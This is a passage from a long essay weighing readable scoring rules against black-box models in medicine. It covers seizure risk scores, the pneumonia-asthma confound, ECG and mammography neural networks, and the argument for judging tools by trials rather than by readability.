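Seriously ill patients can have seizures that nobody at the bedside can see. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, can detect them. Monitoring is expensive, and as *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out, keeping one patient on a machine for longer may leave another without. Doctors used RiskSLIM on 5,427 recordings to build a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates who is likely to have a seizure:

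| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may themselves be seizure activity | 2 |

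The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − total)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested these predictions on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
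| Seizures in the original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Seizures in the new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original data. An hour of recording was often enough. Among patients who had no seizure in that hour and scored 0, about 3% had one within 72 hours. The study used old medical records, though, and counted a finding as absent whenever the records didn't mention it. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports that, in a separate group with acute brain injuries, the AUROC was 0.81 for the score and 0.65 for clinical facts without the EEG.

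Anyone who reads the table can also find a fault. A total of 2 is supposed to mean a 27% risk of seizures, but in both groups, 34% of patients with that total had them. The formula forces the risks onto a fixed curve, but a hospital could print 34% on its own card instead.

The doctors later asked for a version with at most four findings, subject to rules such as that an earlier seizure may never lower the risk. The best possible score under those rules had an AUROC of 0.801, against 0.819 for the six-item score, so the doctors could see how much accuracy they would lose with a shorter score. The best score Ustun and Rudin could produce by rounding under the same rules had an AUROC of about 0.75.

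### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The most famous argument for readable models comes from an American project in the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts. The project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

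Another program, trained on the same data, was less accurate but produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, gives the doctors' explanation in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). Patients with asthma paid attention to their breathing and probably reached hospital sooner. They then usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

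Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. If nearly all the asthmatic patients in the records had intensive care, a model trained on those records would rate them as low-risk. A hospital that followed the model would send them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate at 5%. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data also had intensive care, so learning the asthma pattern would improve the model's score.

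The team rejected the neural network and chose logistic regression. The regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could see asthma's coefficient and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women, who may also get unusually intensive treatment.

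Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of findings

Logistic regression fits a straight line for each finding, whereas here the computer fits a curve, which doctors can view as a graph. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, ten of them for pairs of findings. On test patients its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain.

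The asthma finding is good evidence that reading a model can expose faults that accuracy tests miss, but weaker evidence that hospitals must use a readable model at the bedside. The team found the asthma pattern in a companion model that nobody planned to deploy. A hospital could likewise use a readable model to look for problems in its data before fitting a black box. The risk is that the black box learns something the readable model missed, as the old rules missed chest pain.

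Correcting the fault is harder than finding it. The doctors can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but they have to guess by how much, because the records contain almost no data on asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, because the model could learn the same pattern from related facts, such as wheezing. He adds that the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it.

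### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that a good readable model often exists. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Data from a limited number of patients can't determine which of these models is right, so the set may contain many that work in quite different ways. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin worked on a formal version of this argument with Semenova and Parr.

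If very different methods do about equally well on the same data, that suggests the set of models with similar accuracy is large. This happened with the pneumonia data, where methods from logistic regression to boosted trees all scored between 0.843 and 0.857. Hand's flat maximum is a related idea, but it covers only different weights on the same findings.

The argument makes it likely that an accurate simple model exists, but doesn't guarantee it. RiskSLIM can check part of the claim for a particular data set by finding the best possible five-item score. If that score predicts much less accurately than a black box, no five-item score of that form belongs in the set of models with nearly equal accuracy. The argument is weaker for hospital systems with millions of records, where there is less doubt about which model predicts best and even a small difference in accuracy may be real.

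If many models fit equally well, the choice among them is partly arbitrary, and another good model might use different findings and flag different patients. Rudin sees this as an advantage because doctors can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But the findings that model scores are not necessarily causes of the disease.

### Recent attempts to build readable models

Most score-building methods choose from a fixed list of findings. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, which uses a language model to propose new ones as yes-or-no rules in a restricted format, such as a threshold, a ratio or a change over time. The language model never estimates a patient's risk. Ordinary code tests each rule on patient data, discards weak and redundant ones, and assembles a short checklist in which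 every rule is worth one point.

One of these checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. Three of its four points come from FEV₁, the amount of air a patient can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets one point for a fall of at least 15% from the best value in five years, one for a value of 50% or less, and one for a value of 30% or less. The fourth point is for long courses of intravenous antibiotics, and two points mean high risk. A reader can quickly work out that anyone at 30% or less also meets the 50% rule, and so is high-risk on that measurement alone. That may be sensible, but a lung specialist should confirm it.

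AgentScore did better than earlier automatic methods on eight prediction tasks from two databases of hospital records, and better than established guideline scores on two more tasks with external validation. Its AUROC was comparable to that of readable models with fewer restrictions. But the finished checklist doesn't show how many rules the system tried. The more it tries, the more likely some are to fit by chance, which makes testing on new patients even more important.

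Other work measures how much accuracy a short score loses. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) estimates blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which doctors otherwise measure with an invasive procedure. With five items, the estimate was wrong by 8.5 mmHg on average. With fifty, the error fell to 7.7, close to the 7.6 of a random forest, while a black box that also used heart scans had an error of 6.9. The gap nearly disappears if doctors only want to know whether the pressure is above 25 mmHg. The five-item score was right 86.6% of the time, the random forest 87.1% and the black box with scans 88.6%. About 82% of the cases were above that limit, so none of the tools did much better than always answering "yes". The points in RegScore also aren't whole numbers, so most people would need a calculator.

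Grzeszczyk and colleagues offer another version, in which a neural network computes new weights for each patient from that patient's scans and records. The error falls to 7.2 mmHg. A doctor can read the sum for each patient, but the weights come from a black box, so this version loses most of what Rudin wanted from a readable model.

A model with few inputs can still be hard to read. *Pre-AF 13* (Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts atrial fibrillation within two years in heart patients at a Russian hospital. It has 13 inputs and an AUROC of 0.725, almost the same as the 0.735 achieved with 73 inputs. Four older risk scores had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64 on the same patients, although the new model had the advantage of being built at that hospital. Shakhmatova and colleagues call their model interpretable, but it combines random forests, boosted trees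 and a linear model, and they interpret it by estimating each input's influence afterwards, which is the kind of explanation Rudin objects to. The paper also presents a points score, Pre-AF 9, that meets her standard. The share of patients who developed atrial fibrillation ranged from about 7% in its lowest-risk group to 36% in its highest.

In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) proposes replacing the risk score with a model that finds past patients who resemble the current one and shows the doctor what happened to them. The doctor could count them, remove any who don't belong and see how the rest did. This is still a proposal, and Zheng lists five hypotheses that could refute it. It could also repeat the asthma mistake. A doctor who looked up similar patients with asthma would see that most survived, but would also need to see their treatment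 to understand why.

### Readable to whom?

A model is only readable to people with the right training and enough time. A ward nurse can't check every item in 2HELPS2B as a neurologist can, because the nurse isn't trained to judge whether a mark on the tracing is a rhythmic burst. A hospital committee can work through 56 graphs in an afternoon, but nobody can do that during a night shift. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues use only single points because adding even small whole numbers, such as +5 and −3, can lead to mistakes under pressure. Experiments on readers of transparent models also cast doubt on whether seeing a model's workings is enough to catch its errors.

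A more serious difficulty is that readers notice only what surprises them. Asthma stood out because it appeared to lower risk. If prompt treatment had instead halved the apparent danger of heart failure, the graph would still slope upwards, doctors would approve it, and the model would underestimate the risk for these patients if the treatment changed. Rules about whether a factor may raise or lower the score don't prevent this, and they can even hide a warning. A RiskSLIM score that wasn't allowed to subtract points for asthma would probably have left asthma out, and the developers might never have learned about the intensive care. Developers can guard against this by first fitting the model without the rule.

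The approach has least to offer for images, because a scan doesn't come as a list of findings. Rudin accepts this and describes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate on these pictures as the black box it was based on, and AsymMirai, a model for mammograms, has a similar aim in medicine. These networks show more of their reasoning than a heat map of the areas a network relied on, which can be almost identical for the labels "husky" and "flute". But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so nobody can follow the whole calculation. The alternative, used in 2HELPS2B, is for a specialist to turn the tracing into findings first, but this takes the specialist's time and captures only the patterns that specialists already have names for.

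### What supervisors gain, and what they must still do

At the bedside, the main benefit of a score short enough to read is that doctors can see which factors it omits. If a patient with a 2HELPS2B total of 1 has just stopped taking a seizure drug, the doctor can see that the score does not include this and continue EEG monitoring for longer.

Before a hospital adopts a readable model, its specialists can go through the model's list of findings one by one. For each finding, they should ask how the patients who had it were treated, and whether such patients would still get that treatment if staff followed the score. These questions also matter for a black-box model, but the specialists have no complete list to work through.

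After any change to an item, someone has to record the reason and test the model again. The test result needs careful interpretation. Removing the asthma pattern, for example, would probably lower the model's accuracy on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. A manager who looked only at the AUROC would undo a correction that protects patients.

The hospital must also keep comparing predicted risks with its own patients' outcomes, which is fairly easy for a score with six risk levels. It should also watch for new uses of the score. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the seizure score is also linked to waking up and to death in hospital, and cautions that using it to predict these outcomes needs careful validation. A doctor who can read all six items might easily assume that the score is as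 safe for predicting these outcomes as it is for predicting seizures.

Purchasers and regulators can apply Rudin's weaker proposal by asking the supplier of a black box how well the best readable model performed on the same patients. They should also ask who built the readable model, because a supplier selling a black box has little reason to work hard on a readable alternative.

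## The case that simple rules leave out too much

A tool can be easy to check and still fail the same sort of patient every time. Critics of short rules think they underfit, whether a committee wrote the points or a computer fitted them. A points total groups measurements into bands and discards the differences within each band. Because it only adds points, it cannot account for a sign whose meaning depends on another sign. It also needs a list of findings to start from, which a scan or a heart tracing does not supply.

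### Bands and reversals

On the NEWS2 chart, a pulse of 110 earns 1 point and a pulse of 111 earns 2, the same as a pulse of 130. The overall loss from banding and rounding is often small, as it was for DASHI, but it grows when a whole decision depends on one cut-off.

Adding is a more serious limit. Suppose two signs divide 400 patients into four groups of 100, with these risks of some disease:

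| | Second sign absent | Second sign present |
|---|---|---|
| First sign absent | 5% | 20% |
| First sign present | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a score gives *a* points for the first sign and *b* for the second. Patients with only one sign must rank above patients with neither, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. Patients with both signs then get the highest score, *a* + *b*, although no group has a lower risk. Making either value negative would rank a group with a 20% risk below the patients with neither sign. With one point per sign, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. A rule that flags patients with exactly one sign has an AUROC of 0.67, the highest possible with these two signs.

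Reversals like this are also hard to discover. Patients with the first sign have an average risk of 12.5%, and so do patients without it, so a developer who screened findings one at a time would discard both signs. Anyone who suspects the pattern can add an item for "exactly one sign", but a list of 87 candidate findings, like RiskSLIM's, contains 3,741 pairs and 105,995 triples, and nobody will have thought about most of them. Boosted trees search for combinations automatically, but they can miss a perfectly balanced reversal because neither sign improves the prediction as a first split. As Hand points out, such extreme patterns are rare in real data.

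### Oxygen saturation on two scales

NEWS2's second oxygen scale, for patients who retain carbon dioxide, handles a real reversal: a high saturation on extra oxygen is reassuring in most patients but a warning in these. The two scales score patients on extra oxygen as follows:

| Saturation on extra oxygen | Standard scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 |
| 94% | 1 | 1 |
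| 97% | 0 | 3 |

No single column would work for both groups. On the second scale, the score also depends on whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen, so a saturation of 97% scores 3 on extra oxygen but 0 on room air.

The Royal College of Physicians made this repair by hand, and any nurse can read it. But it could do so only because doctors already understood the physiology, and it added the second scale five years after the original score. A flexible model with access to blood gas results might learn the pattern without being told about it, if enough such patients were in its records. The model might also learn the wrong pattern if those patients had received unusual care, as the asthmatic patients with pneumonia had. Because doctors can't list reversals they haven't noticed, the best they can do is test whether a more flexible model predicts better. The clearest tests so far involve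 signals and images.

### Heart tracings and blocked arteries

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through 12 leads, each a view from a different angle. Doctors use it to decide which patients with chest pain need an emergency procedure to reopen a blocked coronary artery. They look for a raised ST segment, the stretch of the tracing just after the main spike of each heartbeat. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual criteria. The segment must be raised by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads, except in leads V2 and V3, where the minimum is 2 mm for men of 40 and over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women.

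These criteria use one height from each lead. Herman and colleagues' neural network takes in 15,000 numbers, from 2.5 seconds of each of the 12 leads at 500 readings a second. The extra detail might matter because about a third of blocked arteries cause no ST elevation on the first tracing, according to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*. Some of these blockages damage the back of the heart, where the standard leads detect damage poorly. Others are so recent that only the wave after the ST segment has changed shape.

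The network, now sold as Queen of Hearts, learned from 18,616 tracings. In a test on 2,222 patients in Europe and the United States, it found 80.6% of blockages, while the ST criteria found 32.5%. It also gave more false alarms, but when Herman and colleagues raised its threshold to match the criteria's specificity, it still found 65.8%. Two specialists in reading these tracings found 73.0%, with more false alarms than the criteria but fewer than the network at its original threshold. Both had helped to label the network's training data.

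A harder test came out in August 2026. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, applied the network to old tracings from 24,511 consecutive patients who had come to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 had a blocked artery. The comparison included an extended set of criteria, written by people, that adds further views of the heart and special rules for patients whose tracings are abnormal for other reasons. Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages:

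| Tool | Blockages found, of 467 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 243 (52%) | 237 | 51% |
| ST criteria | 107 (23%) | 504 | 17% |
| Extended criteria | about 190 (41%) | about 1,200 | 14% |

The extended criteria close more than half of the gap in sensitivity, but they raise about five times as many false alarms as the network does at a cut-off of 0.5. With the cut-off lowered to 0.05, the network found 300 blockages and raised 818 false alarms, which is still more blockages and fewer false alarms than with the extended criteria.

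Both the network and the ST criteria found a smaller share of blockages than in the 2023 test. Lindow and colleagues think this is because Swedish ambulance crews take patients with obvious ST elevation straight to the heart unit, which leaves the emergency department with the difficult cases. Software measured the ST segments. A doctor measuring them by hand would probably have found more blockages but also raised more false alarms. Three of the nine authors hold shares in the network's maker, though the company ran its software without knowing the diagnoses.

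Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, used far more data, 540,372 Swedish tracings. The labels came from what doctors found inside the arteries during catheterisation, so the network could learn signs that human readers have no name for. On Swedish test patients, it had an AUROC of at least 0.95 and found 87% of blockages at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only 0.3% of the tracings came from patients with a blockage, so there would be about 20 false alarms for every blockage found.

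On patients from a heart hospital in São Paulo, the AUROC fell to 0.83. It was 0.96 for blockages with ST elevation and 0.82 for those without. The European Society of Cardiology's *Can AI improve the detection of occlusion MIs from ECGs* reports a similar gap, 0.98 against 0.85. Networks therefore do best on the patients the old criteria already catch. They do less well on the others, but this is still a gain, because ST criteria can't find a blockage that doesn't raise the ST segment.

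Some evidence also comes from live use. In DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish trial, patients received either the usual classification or a newer approach in which cardiologists actively looked for blockages, depending on which approach the team on duty was using. Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, analysed 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The newer approach identified 63.7% of the blockages, while the guidelines' criteria for high-risk patients identified 7.1%. Its specificity was lower, at 79.9% against 96.4%. Doctors using the newer approach had an AI reading of the tracing, but also bedside ultrasound and instructions to use their judgement, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the AI.

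### Breast cancer risk from the mammogram

The Tyrer-Cuzick model estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her age, family history, hormonal history and past biopsies. It needs a computer, so it isn't strictly a scoring rule, but a doctor can see what goes into it. *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) compared it with Mirai, a neural network that estimates risk over the next five years from the mammogram itself. At Massachusetts General Hospital, Mirai classed 41.5% of the women who developed cancer within five years as high-risk, compared with 22.9% for Tyrer-Cuzick. Mirai also ranked patients well in Sweden and Taiwan, though it had not been trained on patients from either country.

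Part of this lead may come from tumours that were already visible, which a questionnaire cannot detect. Arasu, Habel and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model for 5-year Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, reduced this problem by using only mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. Five AI models, including Mirai, had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a clinical score based on facts such as age, family history and breast density. The mammogram contains information that the questionnaire lacks, but the gain is modest for women whose mammograms are clear.

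Rudin and her colleagues have a different reply. They suspected that much of Mirai's success came from detecting differences between the left and right breasts, which radiologists already look for. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built *AsymMirai* to test this. It keeps Mirai's early layers, which turn each image into a grid of numerical features, and replaces the rest with a comparison of the two sides. The risk score comes from the place where the two sides differ most, which is marked on the image for the radiologist. In a test on mammograms from more than 80,000 patients, AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71.

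So a single understandable idea recovers most of Mirai's accuracy, which is a good reason to doubt that all of the full network's complexity is necessary. But this doesn't show that a simple points total would be enough. A neural network still computes the features, and a radiologist who sees which area raised the score may not see why the network treats that difference as dangerous. A loss of 0.05 is also about as large as the AI models' entire advantage over the clinical score in the study by Arasu and colleagues.

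### Trials of AI-supported screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the readers to find suspicious areas. Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and the reading workload fell by 44%, as Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?*

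A higher detection rate could mean that radiologists are finding dangerous cancers sooner, or that they are finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. The final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, help distinguish these possibilities by counting interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, and it did, but the difference could easily be chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced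 at a later screening or not at all. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is strong evidence that a network can extract useful information from an image, but the comparison was with two radiologists rather than a scoring rule. Another Swedish trial is more relevant to simple rules. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, used a network to pick out the 6.9% of women who looked riskiest despite a clear mammogram, and randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. The scans found 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations. An earlier trial that selected women simply for having very dense breasts found 16.5 per 1,000. The two trials took place in different populations, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide.

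Results can vary with how a clinic uses the software. In a trial published in 2026 and summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, no human read the mammograms that the software classed as low-risk. Workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the clinics also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial did not meet its standard for an acceptable recall rate.

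### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors also decide which patients to send for a stress test or catheterisation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied these decisions at a large American hospital. Their model, which combined boosted trees with a form of regression, used thousands of recorded facts to predict which tests would reveal a blockage that needed treatment. They then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions.

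The doctors overtested some patients and undertested others. They tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these tests seldom led to treatment. They also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom soon had heart attacks or died.

The untested patients may have looked healthier in person than on paper, which could justify not testing them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this by comparing shifts on which doctors happened to test more with shifts on which they tested less. Patients don't choose their shift, so the groups should be similar. High-risk patients who arrived on shifts with more testing were less likely to die over the following year, which is hard to explain if doctors had been right to leave such patients untested. Extra testing brought no such benefit to patients in general.

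The doctors' decisions matched a simple risk model with few variables better than they matched the full model. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, above all chest pain. The full model could identify patients who were at risk because of a combination of age, medical history and less typical symptoms. This is relevant to the three-question tree from Michigan, whose second question is whether chest pain is the main complaint. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer's evidence is mainly about doctors. It shows that thinking too simply about risk leads to deaths, but it doesn't show how well a carefully built score with ten or fifteen items would have done.

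### Cancer risk from the whole record

Screening programmes select people by some of the simplest rules in medicine, such as being over 45 or having smoked. Park, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, compared such criteria with boosted trees that used about 27,000 features from American patients' records, all dating from at least a year before the cancer diagnosis. Their measure was lift, which is how many times more common the cancer is in the flagged group than in everyone. For each criterion, they let the model flag the same share of people:

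| Cancer | Usual criterion | Share flagged | Lift, criterion | Lift, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | BRCA gene mutation | 0.4% | 5.9 | 21.6 |
| Pancreas | Inherited mutation | 1% | 4.7 | 15.3 |
| Liver | Hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 |
| Lung | Smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Bowel | Age 45 or over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 |

The model's advantage is large when a criterion flags few people and nearly disappears when it flags many, partly because the highest possible lift falls as the criterion flags more people. If a criterion flags 64% of people, even a perfect tool that flagged the same number could reach a lift of only 1 / 0.64, or 1.56. Records seem most useful for choosing a few people for an intensive test, and least useful for replacing an age limit that covers most adults.

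The breast model's lift of 21.6 also calls for caution, because some of the women whose cancer it "predicted" had probably already had breast disease. The model's most influential inputs included "carcinoma in situ of the breast", an early form of breast cancer, and "acquired absence of breast", which usually means a mastectomy. Park and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis dates in such records need checking.

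### Weak rivals and unusual patients

Much of this evidence compares a learned model with a weak alternative. Nobody expected a single gene test to find most breast cancers, and a fair comparison for a model with 27,000 features would be a good score with several items. Some studies include no simple rule for comparison. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, predict cancers and heart disease from whole medical histories, but compare their model only with tree-based models and other large models.

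Heart tracings are the best example for this view because the extended criteria were a serious attempt at a better rule, and the network still clearly outperformed them. But the network may not be the best option either. Lindow and colleagues mention another model, built on the same Swedish data, that combines features of the tracing with the patient's history and blood tests, including troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the network. The comparison isn't quite fair, since troponin takes time to rise and to measure, but it suggests that adding a second source of information can help more than analysing the tracing more closely.

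The choice of test patients can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, 679 of the 812 patients had a blocked artery, so a tool that flagged everybody would have been right 84% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes an American registry of 1,032 patients in which AI readings would have cut false alarms from 41.8% to 7.9%. But doctors had already called the emergency team for all of these patients, so the registry can't show how many alarms the AI would raise among other patients with chest pain.

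The 2023 test of Queen of Hearts had a milder version of the same problem. A blocked artery was present in 21.6% of cases, and 78% of the network's alarms were correct. At the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 20% of alarms would have been correct in the Swedish emergency departments, where 1.9% of patients had a blockage. The network did better than that in Sweden, partly because it used a stricter threshold, but the trade-off was that it missed nearly half the blockages.

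### The patients a rule misses

This case rests on the ethical premise that a patient harmed by a rule's simplicity is harmed just as much as one harmed by a black box's mistake. The first kind of harm is easier to overlook. If a doctor applies the ST criteria correctly and a patient with a blocked artery falls just short of them, nobody has broken a rule and there may be no incident to investigate. Heart muscle dies while an artery stays blocked, so delays matter. In the Swedish hospitals, patients with a blockage who met the criteria and had an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries) waited a median of 2.3 hours for it, compared with 13 hours for those who did not meet the criteria. Milder symptoms may explain some of the difference.

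The premise seems right. Rudin puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a black box, but the premise implies that a hospital that keeps a simple rule should also have to show how many patients the rule misses and who they are. It doesn't settle which tool is better, because unnecessary catheterisations also harm patients, and networks also work less well for some patients. When Lindow and colleagues looked only at patients with thickened heart muscle, a pacemaker rhythm or a particular conduction fault, the network's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

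### Supervising a model that nobody can read

A doctor can measure an ST segment with a ruler, but has no similar way to check a network's alarm on a tracing that looks normal. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that human oversight of such readings is limited, and conclude that their model needs randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals use it. The doctor can still check the patient with a repeat tracing, a troponin test and an ultrasound of the heart, which all provide evidence that doesn't depend on the network's reading.

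Managers can run the old rule alongside the new model and review the cases where they disagree. This needn't take long. In the Swedish data, the network flagged 331 patients whom the ST criteria had not flagged, or about three a month in each of the five departments over 20 months. Of these patients, 143 had a blockage. The review would not find the 217 blockages that both methods missed. To find those, somebody has to use later test results and death records to follow up patients whom neither method flagged, and this is the part a busy hospital is most likely to skip.

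When a model uses medical records, a specialist should check its most influential inputs for signs that the patient already had the disease, such as the missing breast in Park and colleagues' data. These inputs don't fully explain the model, but checking them can expose this kind of error.

Managers also have to know which version they are running. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The figure for interval cancers, the ones that screening had missed, barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the mammograms of women with the top score, so installing the newer version changes who gets a second reading. A clinic that installs it should measure its detection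 and recall rates again.

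## The case for judging a tool by testing rather than by readability

Supporters of every view described so far accept that hospitals should measure how well their tools perform. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and argue that if rigorous tests on the right patients show that a tool works, it matters little whether anyone can read it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first making this case for medical AI, in 2019.

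### The analogy with drugs

London's argument compares an opaque model with a drug:

1. Doctors use treatments whose workings nobody understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood.
2. Testing justifies these prescriptions. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. If the treated group does better, the drug probably helped, whatever the mechanism.
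3. A plausible theory is no substitute for a trial. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials proved them wrong.
4. An opaque model resembles a drug with an unknown mechanism. Nobody can follow its workings, but researchers can count its errors and find out whether patients do better when doctors use it.
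5. Hospitals should therefore accept an opaque model on the same kind of evidence as a drug. If they insist on a readable but less accurate tool, some patients will suffer from missed diagnoses or needless tests.

London supports the third step with the record of drug development, where about nine in ten candidates never win approval. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, draw a different lesson from the same failures. Because trials are slow and expensive, they want developers to use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. The two lessons are compatible, since a check can be good enough to reject a model but not to approve one. For example, Grote describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many of them relied on things like text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders,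 and developers could reject those without a trial.

### What a readable score leaves unexplained

London also thinks that reading a model tells us less than supporters of readable models hope, because a list of findings shows what predicts an outcome but not why. In one model he mentions, a negative cocaine test raised a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital. Perhaps doctors order the test mainly for patients they are already worried about, but the model doesn't show whether that is the reason.

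The same is true of a points card. In the chest pain rule, anyone can add the point for the patient's belief about the pain without knowing why that belief predicts heart disease. London warns that people may mistake such a predictor for a cause and try to change it. The original NEWS created such a temptation because turning up a patient's oxygen could lower the score.

He also denies that the asthma case shows a need for readable models. Like Caruana, he thinks the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. He proposes specifying the decision a tool is for, testing it on that decision and restricting it to that use.

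This is sensible, but the old pneumonia records could not have provided the test, because nearly all the asthmatic patients in them had received intensive care. To find the fault by testing alone, the hospital would have had to act on the model's advice, and patients with asthma might have died, a risk that reading a model avoided.

### Why explanations added afterwards may not help

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, distrust explaining a black box with a simpler imitation and don't want regulators to require it. They don't object to models that people can read from the start. Rudin shares their distrust of such explanations but concludes that hospitals should replace the black box, whereas Babic and colleagues would often keep it and test it properly.

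Critics say explaining a tool with a simpler model that imitates it produces "ersatz understanding", in which users feel they know how the tool works but may have learned reasons that played no part in its output. A tiny change to an image can also produce a very different explanation. Investigators who rely on the explanation after a mistake may look for the cause in the wrong place. If regulators approved only tools that a simpler model could imitate well, developers might have to give up accuracy on scans and genetic data.

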